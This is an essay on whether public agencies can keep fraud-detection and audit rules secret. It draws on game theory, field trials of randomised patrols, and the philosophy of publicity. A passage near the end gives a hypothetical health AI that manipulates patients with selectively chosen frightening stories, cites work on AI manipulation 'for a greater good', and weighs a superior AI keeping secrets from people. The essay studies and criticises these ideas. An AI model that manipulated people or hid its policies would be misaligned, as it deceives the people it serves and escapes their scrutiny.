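The list of facts a rule uses is the hardest part to keep secret, because it fits in one document and many people need it for their jobs. Rotterdam released its list in reply to a first request, and thousands of Google's attributes leaked at once. Disclosure matters less when people can't change the facts, such as age and sex in Rotterdam's model. Weights stay secret much longer. SCHUFA's stayed secret for at least six years and Rotterdam's for about five, and parts of MiDAS were still unknown after ten. That may be long enough for an operator who expects to replace its rule every few years.

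A fixed threshold is much harder to keep secret if people can test it, but an operator can use one that changes. Rotterdam ranked everyone and investigated those at the top, so the score that triggered an investigation depended on everyone else's scores and could change every year. The result of a random draw is even easier to protect, because it only has to stay secret until the audit begins.

Partial knowledge can mislead people. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), some customers told consumer advice centres after SCHUFA introduced its new score that they felt forced to avoid switching banks or suppliers in case they lost points. Others couldn't tell why their scores had fallen. The report draws on striking individual complaints, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. But the complaints suggest that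 even a rule its operator calls transparent can leave people guessing, and that an operator whose rule is only partly known has to deal with people who misunderstand it as well as those who understand it.

All these cases come from journalists, campaigners and researchers, who publish what they find. A fraud ring that worked out an agency's weights would keep quiet, so a rule may lose its value against organised fraud years before the public finds out. Some secret rules may also never have been discovered, and their absence from these cases would make secrecy look less durable than it is. An agency can't conclude from the lack of a leak that its rule is still safe. Its first warning might be that audits of high-scoring claims start to find fewer errors, but that would also happen if claimants had become more honest.

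## Whether a published policy can work as well

An agency that can't tell whether fraudsters have worked out its rule might prefer one that still works when everybody knows it. According to the fourth premise, no such rule would do as well as a secret one. The strategy-robust rule in the Nairobi experiment came fairly close. When published, it produced about 9% more error than a standard rule kept secret. An agency can also publish the odds of an audit and hide only the outcome of the draw, or publish forecasts that already allow for how people will react to them.

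### Publishing the odds of an audit

Suppose a false claim gains a claimant 1 if the agency misses it and costs her 4 if an audit catches it. If the agency audits a share *q* of all claims at random, she can expect cheating to gain her:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

The average gain from cheating is negative whenever *q* is above 20%. If the agency publishes a rate of 25%, cheating loses 0.25 per claim on average, so a claimant who goes by the average will be honest. The agency has to hide only whether her claim is in this month's draw.

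The table shows what happens when people have to guess the rate.

| Real audit rate | Rate people believe | Gain they expect from cheating | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% (published) | −0.25 | Stay honest |
| 25% | 10% | +0.50 | Cheat, and lose 0.25 on average |
| 10% | 10% (published) | +0.50 | Cheat, and gain 0.50 on average |
| 10% | 25% | −0.25 | Stay honest |

In the second row, the agency audits often enough to deter everyone, but it deters nobody because people don't know the odds. It still pays three-quarters of the false claims, and it punishes people who would have been honest had they known. Secrecy helps only in the last row, where people think the agency is stricter than it is. Work on reputations by Cripps and colleagues suggests that this kind of deterrent fades. An agency also can't reliably publish only its high rates, because people would learn to treat silence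 as a sign of a low one.

Published odds deter people only if the agency can carry out enough audits. At an audit rate of *q*, the penalty must be more than (1 − q)/q times the gain from cheating to deter it. With a penalty of four times the gain, an agency that handles three million claims a year would have to audit more than 600,000 of them. If it had the staff to audit only 5%, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times the gain, which would be very harsh on anyone whose honest mistake looked like fraud. With smaller penalties, it could publish a high audit rate for only some kinds of claim, as Lazear's example suggests.

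### Why the best odds can be public

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who randomises in the best possible way loses nothing if the opponent knows the odds of each move, a result called the *minimax theorem*.

Suppose a cheat can gain £300 by hiding earnings or £100 by inflating his rent, and the agency has time to check only one of the two on each claim. If it checks the one he lied about, it always catches him and he gains nothing. If the agency always checks earnings, he lies about rent and gains £100. If it tosses a coin, he lies about earnings and gains £150 on average. The agency's best policy is to check earnings 75% of the time. Either lie then gains him £75 on average, so knowing the odds doesn't help him.

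Hiding the odds wouldn't help the agency against a capable cheat either. If he lies about earnings a quarter of the time and about rent the rest of the time, he averages £75 whichever item the agency checks, and he can do this without knowing anything about its policy. In general, if L(p, r) is the agency's average loss when it uses the odds *p* and the cheat uses the odds *r*, the theorem is:

min over p of max over r of L(p, r) = max over r of min over p of L(p, r)

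On the left side, the agency announces its odds and the cheat responds, and on the right side they swap roles. The two sides are equal, so neither does worse by announcing first.

A secret policy can sometimes do better than the result the theorem guarantees the agency. If most cheats lie about earnings because it pays more, an agency that secretly checks earnings every time will catch all the cheats who do so. Once they notice and switch to lying about rent, the agency's loss rises to £100 a claim. Secrecy therefore has some value against people who play badly, but an agency that depends on it is relying on them not to improve.

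Cryptographers follow a similar idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. In the audit example, the published odds correspond to the system and the draw to the key. If somebody leaks this month's draw, the agency can make a new one.

The principle doesn't extend easily to a list of signs of fraud. An agency can replace a leaked key with another random number, but it can't replace a leaked list that way, because each sign has to match something fraudsters do.

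### Random patrols at airports and ports

Security agencies have used randomised schedules based on this theory since 2007. The theory treats a guard and an attacker as players in a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual reason for assuming that the attacker sees the guard's strategy, which is that an attacker can watch many patrols and learn how often the guards visit each place.

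Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Stackelberg Security Games* with two guards and four sites. Attacking the most tempting site gains the attacker 10 if it is unguarded and costs him 5 if it is guarded. Attacking the least tempting site gains or costs him 1. The best policy guards the most tempting site two-thirds of the time and the least tempting site half the time, and covers the other two often enough that an attack on any of the four gains him nothing on average.

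Knowing the odds can even make the attacker less dangerous. At these odds, the defender loses 0.5 on average from an attack on the least tempting site and 4.7 from an attack on the most tempting. The defender can make the least tempting site the attacker's best choice by guarding it slightly less and the others slightly more, but this works only if the attacker knows the odds.

Los Angeles airport has used a system of this kind, called ARMOR, to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Police previously set up one checkpoint for a whole day and rotated its position in a fixed order that anyone could learn. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) calculated in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule would protect the airport better than six teams that patrolled all terminals equally often at random. They also cite laboratory experiments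 in which volunteers tried to rob a defended treasure. ARMOR's odds worked better than equal odds, whether the volunteers knew nothing about the defence or knew its exact odds. But Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly measure deterrence at the airport, because that would mean counting attacks that never happened.

The US Coast Guard began using a similar system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in April 2011. Shieh and colleagues (2012), who developed it, compared patrols before and after. The old schedule had an obvious weekly pattern, with few patrols on one day, and the new one did not. A Coast Guard team that played terrorists judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, although the port had no extra boats or crews. The crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedule may not account for all of the improvement.

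The strongest field test took place on the Los Angeles Metro in 2013, where pairs of officers checked tickets on one line for 21 days. On some days they followed a schedule based on game theory, and on others a schedule that chose every available move with equal probability. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues report these averages for every 30 minutes of patrol:

| | Game-theory schedule | Equal-odds schedule |
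|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Fare dodgers caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |

The officers could override the equal-odds schedule when another place looked more promising, and they did so on eight of the ten days. They still caught about 60% more people with the game-theory schedule. But about 16% of the passengers checked were fare dodgers under both schedules, so the advantage came almost entirely from sending officers where they could check more people. Delle Fave and colleagues also point out that passengers had too little time to learn the odds, so the experiment couldn't show how they would respond.

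These agencies designed their schedules to withstand observation, which is different from publishing the odds. The Coast Guard blurred the numbers on its published patrol charts for security reasons. In simulations by Shieh and colleagues, attackers who misjudged the odds did less damage than attackers who knew them exactly, so the Coast Guard may have been right to keep attackers somewhat uncertain. The simulated attackers made mistakes even when they knew the odds, which the minimax theorem doesn't allow for.

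### What random audits cost

Random audits catch fewer offenders per audit than well-targeted ones. The DWP compares its advances model with a control group of randomly selected requests. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as good as random selection at finding requests that staff then judged to be fraudulent. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 20 of them and 1,000 targeted checks about 60.

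That comparison measures detection, but published odds are mainly meant to deter. If a published rate deterred all cheating, audits would find no fraud, and a manager who judged them by their results would want to cut them. Cutting them would let cheating start again, so an agency that relies on random audits has to keep funding them even when they seem to achieve nothing.

Most of those checks are also of honest people. At a rate of 25%, the agency would audit 750,000 claims a year. A check can be fairly light. The DWP found that when staff approved an advance the model had flagged, the claimant typically waited one day longer than someone whose request went through automatically. A full review takes more of the claimant's time.

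Random audits give an unbiased picture of how people behave, which targeted audits can't. An agency that checks only suspicious claims learns little about the rest, so its model can become outdated without anyone noticing. The DWP told MPs in December 2025 that it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of advance requests that were fraudulent. It inferred the level from wider fraud statistics instead, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranged from zero to £60 million.

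Agencies can combine the two methods. The DWP already sends staff a mixture of random and high-risk requests without saying which are which. An agency could go further and publish a minimum audit rate for everybody, then use its remaining staff to check the claims that look most suspicious.

People may also doubt that the draw is random. Coast Guard staff asked whether PROTECT had a fault because none of its 60 test patrols started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But if all 24 hours were equally likely, chance alone would leave about two of them unused. A claimant who faces three audits in a row has even less reason to trust the agency, unless it can prove that the draw was fair.

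### Deterrents and promises need an audience

Suppose the agency decides that anyone who reports their own mistake within a month will face no penalty. If it keeps this policy secret, nobody will come forward because of it. Likewise, a threat can't deter people who don't know about it, as with the secret 25% audit rate.

The agency in Cripps and colleagues' example, which prefers light audits whatever claimants do, faces this problem. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) uses a game with the same payoffs to show the advantage of commitment. In that game, the claimant gets 1 if she is honest under a thorough audit or cheats under a light one, and 0 otherwise.

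The agency gets a payoff of 1 if claimants can't see how it audits, and 2 if it publicly commits to thorough audits. It does best by publicly committing to audit thoroughly slightly more than half the time. That is just enough to keep claimants honest, and the agency averages almost 2.5 because nearly half of its audits are light ones, which bring it 3 instead of 2. If it secretly decided to audit thoroughly, claimants would still cheat and it would get 0.

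In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir proved a general version of this result. A player who commits to a randomised strategy that the other player sees does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both choose at the same time. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem means that the player does equally well either way. In other games, such as this one, the player can do better by committing visibly than by keeping the strategy secret. According to Podimata, research on strategic classification borrowed the assumption of visible commitment, which is why its models usually have the decision-maker announce its rule first.

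But the announcement has to be binding, because claimants who know the agency prefers light audits won't believe a statement of intent. Setting the odds by law, or having an outsider check them, would make the commitment more credible.

Claimants also have to see the commitment clearly, and theorists disagree about how clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the first player's move destroys the advantage of going first. Suppose claimants see a report on how the agency audits, and it is wrong 1% of the time. If claimants are sure that the agency audits thoroughly, they will dismiss a report of light audits as an error and stay honest. But then the agency can switch to light audits without prompting anyone to cheat, so claimants have no reason to be sure. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the agency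 audits lightly and everyone cheats.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the audit game, the agency audits thoroughly 99% of the time. Because it audits lightly the rest of the time, claimants take a report of light audits seriously, and about half of those who see one cheat. This deters the agency from auditing lightly more often. The agency gets about 1.99, compared with 2 if claimants saw its audits perfectly. Even if reports were wrong 10% of the time, it would get about 1.88.

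In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same strategic structure as the audit game. The table shows how many of the 20 first movers in each group made the move that corresponds to a thorough audit.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
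| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With a 1% error rate, almost all the first movers had learned to commit by the last round, as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With a 10% error rate, most of them didn't commit at first, so unclear signals did make commitment harder. (Huck and Müller think the dip in the group with perfect signals was due to boredom.)

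If checking a policy takes a little effort or expense, that can do the same damage as a small chance of error. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a second player who can predict the first player's move won't go to even slight trouble to check it, and the first player then has no reason to keep the commitment. The advantage of commitment returns if people are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that it can also survive in contests where the second player decides how much effort or money to spend on an accurate signal. An agency that wants its audit rate to deter people would still be wise to print it on the claim form, where they can read it with almost no effort.

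### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Publishing the odds doesn't solve the problem that the social model may stop being true once people respond. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the political scientist Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, argued that a forecaster can allow for their response in advance.

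Suppose a candidate will win 56% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. If a forecaster publishes a share *x*, some supporters of the candidate who seems to be ahead stay at home, and the vote becomes:

0.56 − 0.2(x − 0.5)

If the forecaster publishes 56%, the candidate gets 54.8% and the forecast is wrong. But if the forecaster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 0.56 − 0.2 × 0.05, which is exactly 55%, so the forecast is right even though everyone has read it and reacted to it. The forecaster can find this number by setting the vote equal to the published forecast, *x*, and solving for *x*.

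A forecast that still matches the vote after voters react to it is called a *fixed point*. One always exists if the vote changes without jumps as the forecast rises. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so somewhere from 0% to 100% the forecast must equal the vote. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several numbers at once.

The audit agency could use the same method and publish its audit rate together with the share of false claims it expects once people know that rate. In Lucas's notation, it would use θ(λ) for the policy λ it is announcing, instead of the θ it measured under the old policy. Its social model would then describe people who know the policy, so publishing the policy wouldn't by itself make the model false.

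The agency would need to know how people react, and it may have no data on that before it publishes anything. A rough estimate still helps. If the reaction in the election were 0.5 instead of the assumed 0.2, the corrected forecast of 55% would be wrong by 1.5 percentage points, but the uncorrected forecast of 56% would be wrong by 3.

Trial and error finds an accurate forecast only if the reaction to each forecast is weak enough. A forecaster might start at 56% and keep publishing the latest result as the next forecast. If each extra point in the forecast lowers the result by 0.2 points, the forecasts go to 54.8%, then 55.04%, and soon settle at 55%. If each extra point lowers the result by 1.5 points, they go to 47%, then 60.5%, and swing more widely each time, although a forecast of 52.4% would have come true. Björkegren and colleagues' retrained rule kept swinging for a similar reason.

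If behaviour jumps, every possible forecast may turn out wrong. Suppose the agency audits 25% of claims when it forecasts a lot of cheating and 10% when it forecasts little, and every claimant faces the gain of 1 and the penalty of 4. Everyone cheats when it forecasts little cheating and nobody cheats when it forecasts a lot, so both forecasts are wrong. Real claimants differ in how much they fear a penalty, so they would change their behaviour at different audit rates and the jump would be less sharp. The agency could also raise its audit rate gradually as its forecast rises.

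Several different forecasts can also each come true if published. Suppose 5% of claimants cheat when they think cheating is rare, and 40% cheat when they think it is common. A forecast of either 5% or 40% would be accurate once published, so the agency would determine how much cheating there is by choosing between them. It couldn't justify that choice on the grounds of accuracy.

Some accurate forecasts are harmful. Suppose a lender predicts that people in a poor district will default, charges them higher interest because of the prediction, and so causes the defaults. The lender's published forecast is correct, but its borrowers are worse off. An operator that checks only whether its forecasts come true will never discover this harm.

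### Tasks that still seem to need a hidden rule

None of these methods works well for catching determined adversaries by signs they could easily remove. Suppose a gang files hundreds of false claims using the same few phone numbers. The repeated numbers are an excellent clue, because honest claimants rarely share a phone number with dozens of strangers. But if the agency announces that it looks for repeated numbers, the gang can buy more SIM cards the same day and keep filing false claims.

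A strategy-robust rule would give little weight to a sign so easy to fake. Random audits would select the gang's claims no more often than anyone else's. The agency could publish an accurate forecast that allowed for the gang's reaction, but the forecast would be that the sign no longer works. Publishing the odds of an audit may not deter the gang either. If it uses stolen identities, it never pays the penalty of 4, so, ignoring the cost of filing claims, cheating is worthwhile at any audit rate below 100%.

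The fourth premise therefore seems to hold for this task, though the DWP's figures suggest a limit to how much publication could hurt fraud detection. If publication made its advances model useless, the department could fall back on random checks, each of which would find about a third as much fraud as a check does now. The loss might be smaller, because claimants can't change every fact the model uses. The department hasn't published how much of the model's advantage depends on signs that fraudsters could remove.

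An agency could also limit how much depends on the secret. If it had the staff to audit 25% of claims, it could publish a random audit rate of 21% for everyone and use hidden signs to choose the remaining audits. The published rate would deter ordinary claimants, and the hidden signs would help catch gangs that no penalty can reach. If the signs leaked, the agency would catch fewer gangs until it found new signs, but an ordinary claimant would still lose by cheating.

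## Whether a just policy must survive being made public

An agency may catch more fraud gangs by using a few secret signs of fraud than by using any rule it could publish. Under the fifth premise, the agency may keep those signs secret because nothing the affected people are entitled to outweighs the gain. In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a reason to doubt this kind of argument. He held that a policy is unjust, whatever good it does, if it has to stay secret because everyone would oppose it.

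### Kant's publicity test

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) translates it. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, such as "audit the claims most likely to be false". The *publicity test* asks whether an operator could openly declare its principle to the people subject to it. Kant's argument has four steps:

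1. Justice is something people can know publicly, so anyone who claims a right to act must be able to declare the claim.
2. If declaring a maxim would defeat its purpose, whoever acts on it has to keep it secret.
3. If declaring it would inevitably provoke everyone's opposition, and we can foresee this by reason alone, the opposition can only come from the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone.
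4. A maxim like that is therefore unjust.

One of Kant's examples is a state that makes promises but means to break them if its survival is at stake. If it announced this, other states would refuse to ally with it.

The test is hypothetical, so an agency can pass it without publishing anything, as long as a rational public could accept the principle. The legal philosopher David Luban nevertheless thought that officials are most likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if they expect to face it. The evidence on how publicity affects people is mixed. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that an audience forces speakers to give impartial reasons, which they may come to believe. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Naurin's study of industry lobbyists in the European Union found that they appealed to their own interests more in public than in private.

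Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is just. Kant himself pointed out that someone with decidedly superior power doesn't need to hide his plans. A ruler who is sure of his power can announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, while the rebels have to keep their plans secret. The test therefore restrains powerful operators least. An AI that controlled everyone's benefits and couldn't be switched off could announce a cruel policy and still carry it out.

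Kant added that any maxim that needs publicity to succeed is consistent with justice, because it must serve an end the public shares. Published audit odds need publicity, since they deter only people who know about them. But a government's threat to shoot protesters needs publicity for the same reason, so Kant's second principle seems too permissive.

### Rawls's public rules

The American philosopher John Rawls held that principles of justice should be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this publicity condition into three requirements. The principles must not depend on anyone's ignorance of them, people must be able to tell what the principles demand, and they must be able to check, at least roughly, whether others comply.

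Rawls's work suggests three reasons for this. People can freely accept the limits on their lives only if they understand them. Citizens who can see one another doing their part also share something valuable, as members of an orchestra do when they can hear each other play. And people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice can make demands nobody can state precisely. In wartime Britain everyone had to "do his bit", though no one could say exactly how much that was. One reply is that vague demands are acceptable when the burden on people is small relative to the good they do, but that people need clearer rules as that relative burden grows.

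Rawls's condition applies to principles of justice, and it doesn't obviously cover every rule an agency uses. A claimant can know that she must report her earnings truthfully without knowing which claims the AI will audit. Hiding what she must report would be secret law, which is harder to defend. The requirement that people can check compliance is a stronger objection to hiding the audit rule, because claimants who can't see the rule have to rely on whatever the agency publishes about its effects, such as the DWP's figures on nationality.

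### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

As a utilitarian, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that an act may be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. When people find out about an act, their reactions are among its consequences, so hiding the act can change whether it is right.

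Sidgwick thought that lying and celibacy would both be disastrous if everybody practised them. Society can safely call celibacy permissible, because most people will still want to marry. But if it called useful lies permissible, people would become less reluctant to lie and would do it too often. Secrecy is needed only where knowing the rule changes what people do, which is the situation described in the first premise of the argument for secret policies.

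Sidgwick also concluded that the doctrine itself should stay fairly secret, which goes further than ordinary official secrecy. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, but the law openly allows this. Sidgwick would hide the permission too, and so give up what later writers call second-order publicity, which is openness about the fact that there are secrets.

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In one of their examples, a soldier with two small children deserts, and the penalty is life in prison. The general secretly lets him off and gives him work behind the lines. The army would fight less well if other soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but if nobody finds out, the children keep their father and the army loses nothing.

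Charity is another example. Asking people to give away everything they can spare may put most of them off, while asking for 10% raises more money. Someone who believes in the stricter standard should then promote the 10% rule in public, give more herself, and tell a friend the truth if he is one of the few who could live up to it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's most extreme case is a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use his organs to save four others. They accept that this would be right if the secret were perfectly safe and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again. In the real world, they say, nobody should advise a doctor to do it, even privately. Many readers will count this conclusion against the theory. They reply that it is good for people to be shocked, because a society that openly accepted such killings would be worse. This reply makes their view hard to refute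 by appealing to people's moral reactions.

Their strongest argument, which doesn't depend on the surgeon, is that we can't use a definition of morality to decide whether someone should do something that would have the best results only if it stayed secret. Rawls and the philosopher Bernard Gert treat publicity as part of what makes something a moral principle, but whether to do such a thing is still a real moral question.

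### Williams and Hooker against a secret morality

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he objected that it divides society into a class that knows the real justification for the rules and a class that simply follows them. He thought Sidgwick had "a deluded idea" of what the first class would be like in practice. He also saw a conflict within the theory, because honesty and loyalty have their good effects only if people value them for their own sake, while the utilitarian who encourages them sees them as tools.

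De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much of this. They imagine colonial administrators who discuss their policies with each other and the imperial government but never with the people they rule. Such administrators will tend to convince themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think secrecy is usually a mistake, since open discussion exposes errors, a shared moral code builds trust, and elites find it easy to justify their own privileges. They add that most people want others to be honest with them. On some versions of utilitarianism, deceiving such people makes their lives worse even if they never find out.

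The remaining dispute is about exceptions. In *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), Kogelmann tried to derive a complete ban on secret official reasons from Williams's arguments and concluded that none of them could support it. Williams gives good grounds for distrusting secretive rulers, but he doesn't show that they are always wrong.

Brad Hooker offers a principle that would rule out most of the exceptions. As a *rule-consequentialist*, he thinks people should follow the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. Suppose a million people can understand only very simple rules, and one genius could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker says the genius should still follow the simple rules, unless that would lead to disaster.

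De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this exception against Hooker. They put the genius in a platoon whose members have learned never to retreat without orders, because they would panic if they had to judge for themselves. The genius correctly sees that the position is lost, runs away and survives. A television crew then asks him why he left. If he says that soldiers may break the rule to avoid disaster, others will start to run at the slightest danger and the country may fall. He has to lie to prevent that disaster, so Hooker's exception seems to require the secrecy that Hooker rejects.

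In his reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker defended the idea that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, guiding behaviour and justifying it to others. He also pointed to a strange result of the opposing view. If blaming and punishing people are also right whenever they have the best consequences, it may be right to punish someone for doing the right thing. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), Hooker noted that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that rules should make up our public morality. If nobody deserves blame for following the best public rules, it's unclear what a secret standard of rightness adds.

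Even the leading defenders of secret morality think openness should be the norm, so an agency that wants to rely on their argument has to show that its policy is one of the exceptions. This dispute doesn't settle whether secrecy can ever be right.

### Rejection and evasion

Kant's test seems to rule out too much. Police who plan a surprise raid on the mafia can't announce the date, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) gives the similar example of a government that plans to devalue its currency on a certain day.

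One solution is to describe the policy more generally. Police, for example, can openly say that they raid criminals without warning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody has shown how general the description should be. Many harmless policies fail the test when they are described in enough detail, and a vague enough description can let bad ones pass.

Luban suggested a better solution, which is that a policy's failure when made public is a sign of injustice only if whatever causes the failure is itself at least partly justified. In another of Kant's examples, a large state plans to annex a small neighbour. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite to stop it, and they would have every right to, so the failure is a sign that the plan is unjust. A police raid would also fail if mafiosi heard about it and hid their weapons, but this is not a sign that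 the raid is unjust, because they have no right to hide them.

A policy can fail once it is public because people would *reject* it, for instance by protesting or voting the government out, or because some people would *evade* it while continuing to do what it legitimately aims to stop. Kant's wording fits the view that only rejection matters, since he infers injustice from universal opposition, and evasion by some people, such as fraudsters dodging an audit, is not universal opposition. His examples are less clear, because he often treats a plan's failure alone as proof that it is unjust.

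Luban's version of the test doesn't rule out the raid, but we can apply it only if we already know whose resistance is justified. We therefore can't use it to work out from scratch what is just. In Xinjiang, someone who deleted WhatsApp to avoid detention was evading a secret rule, and she was entitled to do so because the rule was unjust. The risk of evasion helps to justify secrecy only when the policy has a legitimate aim.

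Some people who learn how a policy works respond by taking more of what it offers, which is neither rejection nor evasion. When Wang and Fielbaum's simulated drivers understood how the platform paid for moves, they accepted more of the payments it offered. Under Luban's version, this is a reason against the secrecy, because the drivers had a right to the money. The same would be true if an agency kept a benefit quiet so that fewer people would claim it.

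### Hard cases

The table applies Luban's version to five policies that depend on secrecy.

| Policy | What stays secret | How people who knew could defeat it | Would they be entitled to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen exam papers | The questions, until the exam | Pupils could memorise the answers | No |
| Unannounced inspections | The date | A care home could improve its standards for one day | No |
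| Undercover policing | Which people are officers | Suspects could avoid them, and others could refuse to be deceived | Suspects no, others often yes |
| A fraud-detection threshold | The score that leads to a check | Fraudsters could stay just below it | No, if the score is fair |
| An AI that steers people's choices | Its method | The people it steers could discount what it tells them | Usually yes |

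Keeping exam questions and inspection dates secret is easy to defend. Everyone knows the general policy, and the secrecy ends on the day of the exam or inspection. Honest pupils also benefit, because their marks would mean little if others had seen the questions.

Undercover police deceive people as well as withhold information from them. Hunt (2023) argues in *Good Faith as a Normative Foundation of Policing* that the police owe the public good faith, and that deception as serious as fraud is justified only as a narrowly limited tool of investigation. A police force could openly say that its officers sometimes pose as drug buyers. If it said that they also befriend members of lawful campaign groups to learn about the members' private lives, people with no crime to hide would object.

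An honest claimant has little reason to care exactly where the fraud threshold is, but more reason to care what goes into her score. Rotterdam could have told everyone that it investigated the people with the highest scores. It might have met much more opposition if it had said that being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. An operator that describes its own policy can always choose the vaguer description.

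A reasonable rule would be to describe the policy in enough detail for people to decide whether they object, and leave out only what someone would need to evade it. But sometimes the same detail is needed for both. For example, a phone number that appears on many claims may belong to a gang or to a hostel where residents share a phone. Telling the residents that shared numbers count against them would also tell the gang, which could then use a different number for each claim.

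Suppose a health AI is used to keep patients taking their medicine. It tells each patient true stories about people who stopped and became ill, choosing the ones most likely to frighten that patient. More patients take their medicine as a result. If patients knew how the AI chose the stories, they would give the stories less weight and the method would stop working.

These patients share the AI's aim of keeping them well. They would object to its method, with good reason, because a fair sample of stories might lead them to a different decision about their own treatment. This policy fails on Luban's version. A patient could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance that the AI may use whatever stories work and needn't tell her how it picks them. Her agreement would justify steering her, but not steering patients who never agreed.

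De Lazari-Radek and Singer would presumably ask how many lives the method saved and how strongly patients wanted honesty. If it saved thousands of lives and nobody ever found out, they might approve. The AI would not need bad motives to use such a method. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) point out that an AI needs a model of people to work well with them, and that the same model allows it to manipulate them for some greater good. They argue that such manipulation can grow out of ordinary cooperation, without malice.

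### Telling rejection from evasion when the rule is secret

While a rule is secret, people can't object to its details or deliberately work around them, so nobody can see which they would have done. The Dutch State said that people who knew SyRI's indicators could adjust their conduct, but keeping the indicators secret also prevented people from objecting to them. An operator who expects people to reject a rule has an interest in saying they would evade it, and officials who believe in their system may say this sincerely.

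There is sometimes evidence of why an operator keeps a rule secret. Suppose the rule selects people for audit by age or sex, which they can't change to evade it. An operator that hides this rule may fear objections, or may worry that groups it rarely audits will start to cheat once they know. It could address the second worry by publishing a minimum audit rate for everyone. If it still wanted to hide the rule, fear of objections would be the more likely reason.

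An operator could also publish a rule after retiring it. Nobody gains by evading a rule that no longer applies, so any objections are good evidence that people reject the rule, though they come too late for those it has already harmed. This works only if the new rule relies on different signs of fraud. Otherwise, fraudsters can learn about the new rule from the old one.

Even a clear public reaction needs interpreting. Coates (1998), in a review of *The Theory of Institutional Design*, which contains Luban's chapter, explains that Luban didn't want to settle the matter by opinion poll. South Africa's National Party, which built apartheid, won every whites-only general election from 1948 to 1989, but that didn't make apartheid just. A majority might likewise approve of an audit rule that falls mainly on migrants. The test is whether the people who bear the burden have good reason to reject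 it.

### Whether a wiser AI could keep better secrets

Sidgwick's argument for secrecy depends on an enlightened few who know better than everyone else. Human officials rarely fit that description, but a very capable AI might. Like the genius in Hooker's example, it could be surrounded by people who can't follow its reasoning. The wider the gap in understanding, the more likely those people are to misunderstand a complicated rule, which was one of Sidgwick's reasons for hiding such rules.

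As Coates summarises it, Luban's defence of publicity depends on how a society chooses its rulers. If the method picked only wise people who acted in the public interest, there would be no reason to object when they hid things for the public's good. Actual methods pick people who are no wiser or kinder than the rest of us, so their policies should have to withstand publicity. Developers can shape and test an AI far more thoroughly than voters can test a politician. The University of Cambridge essay *Living with artificial intelligence* argues that, for safety's sake, we should want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. If developers built such a machine, Luban's argument would not apply to it.

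But people would have to know that they had succeeded. Luban insisted that even if the public is foolish, there must also be reason to think its leaders know better. Secrecy removes some of the best evidence that they do. *Opaque Benevolence*, an online essay, warns of AI authorities that are "benevolent" only because they say so. Tests before release would help, but they can't show how a hidden policy treats people once it is in use. An AI's intelligence is weak evidence of good intentions, since it could predict people's behaviour extremely well and still serve an operator who wants to save money at those people's expense.

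An AI can also know a great deal in general and still be wrong about a particular person. The woman police in Xinjiang detained over her sister's phone calls could have explained those calls. De Lazari-Radek and Singer make the same point about colonial administrators, who never heard the objections that would have corrected them.

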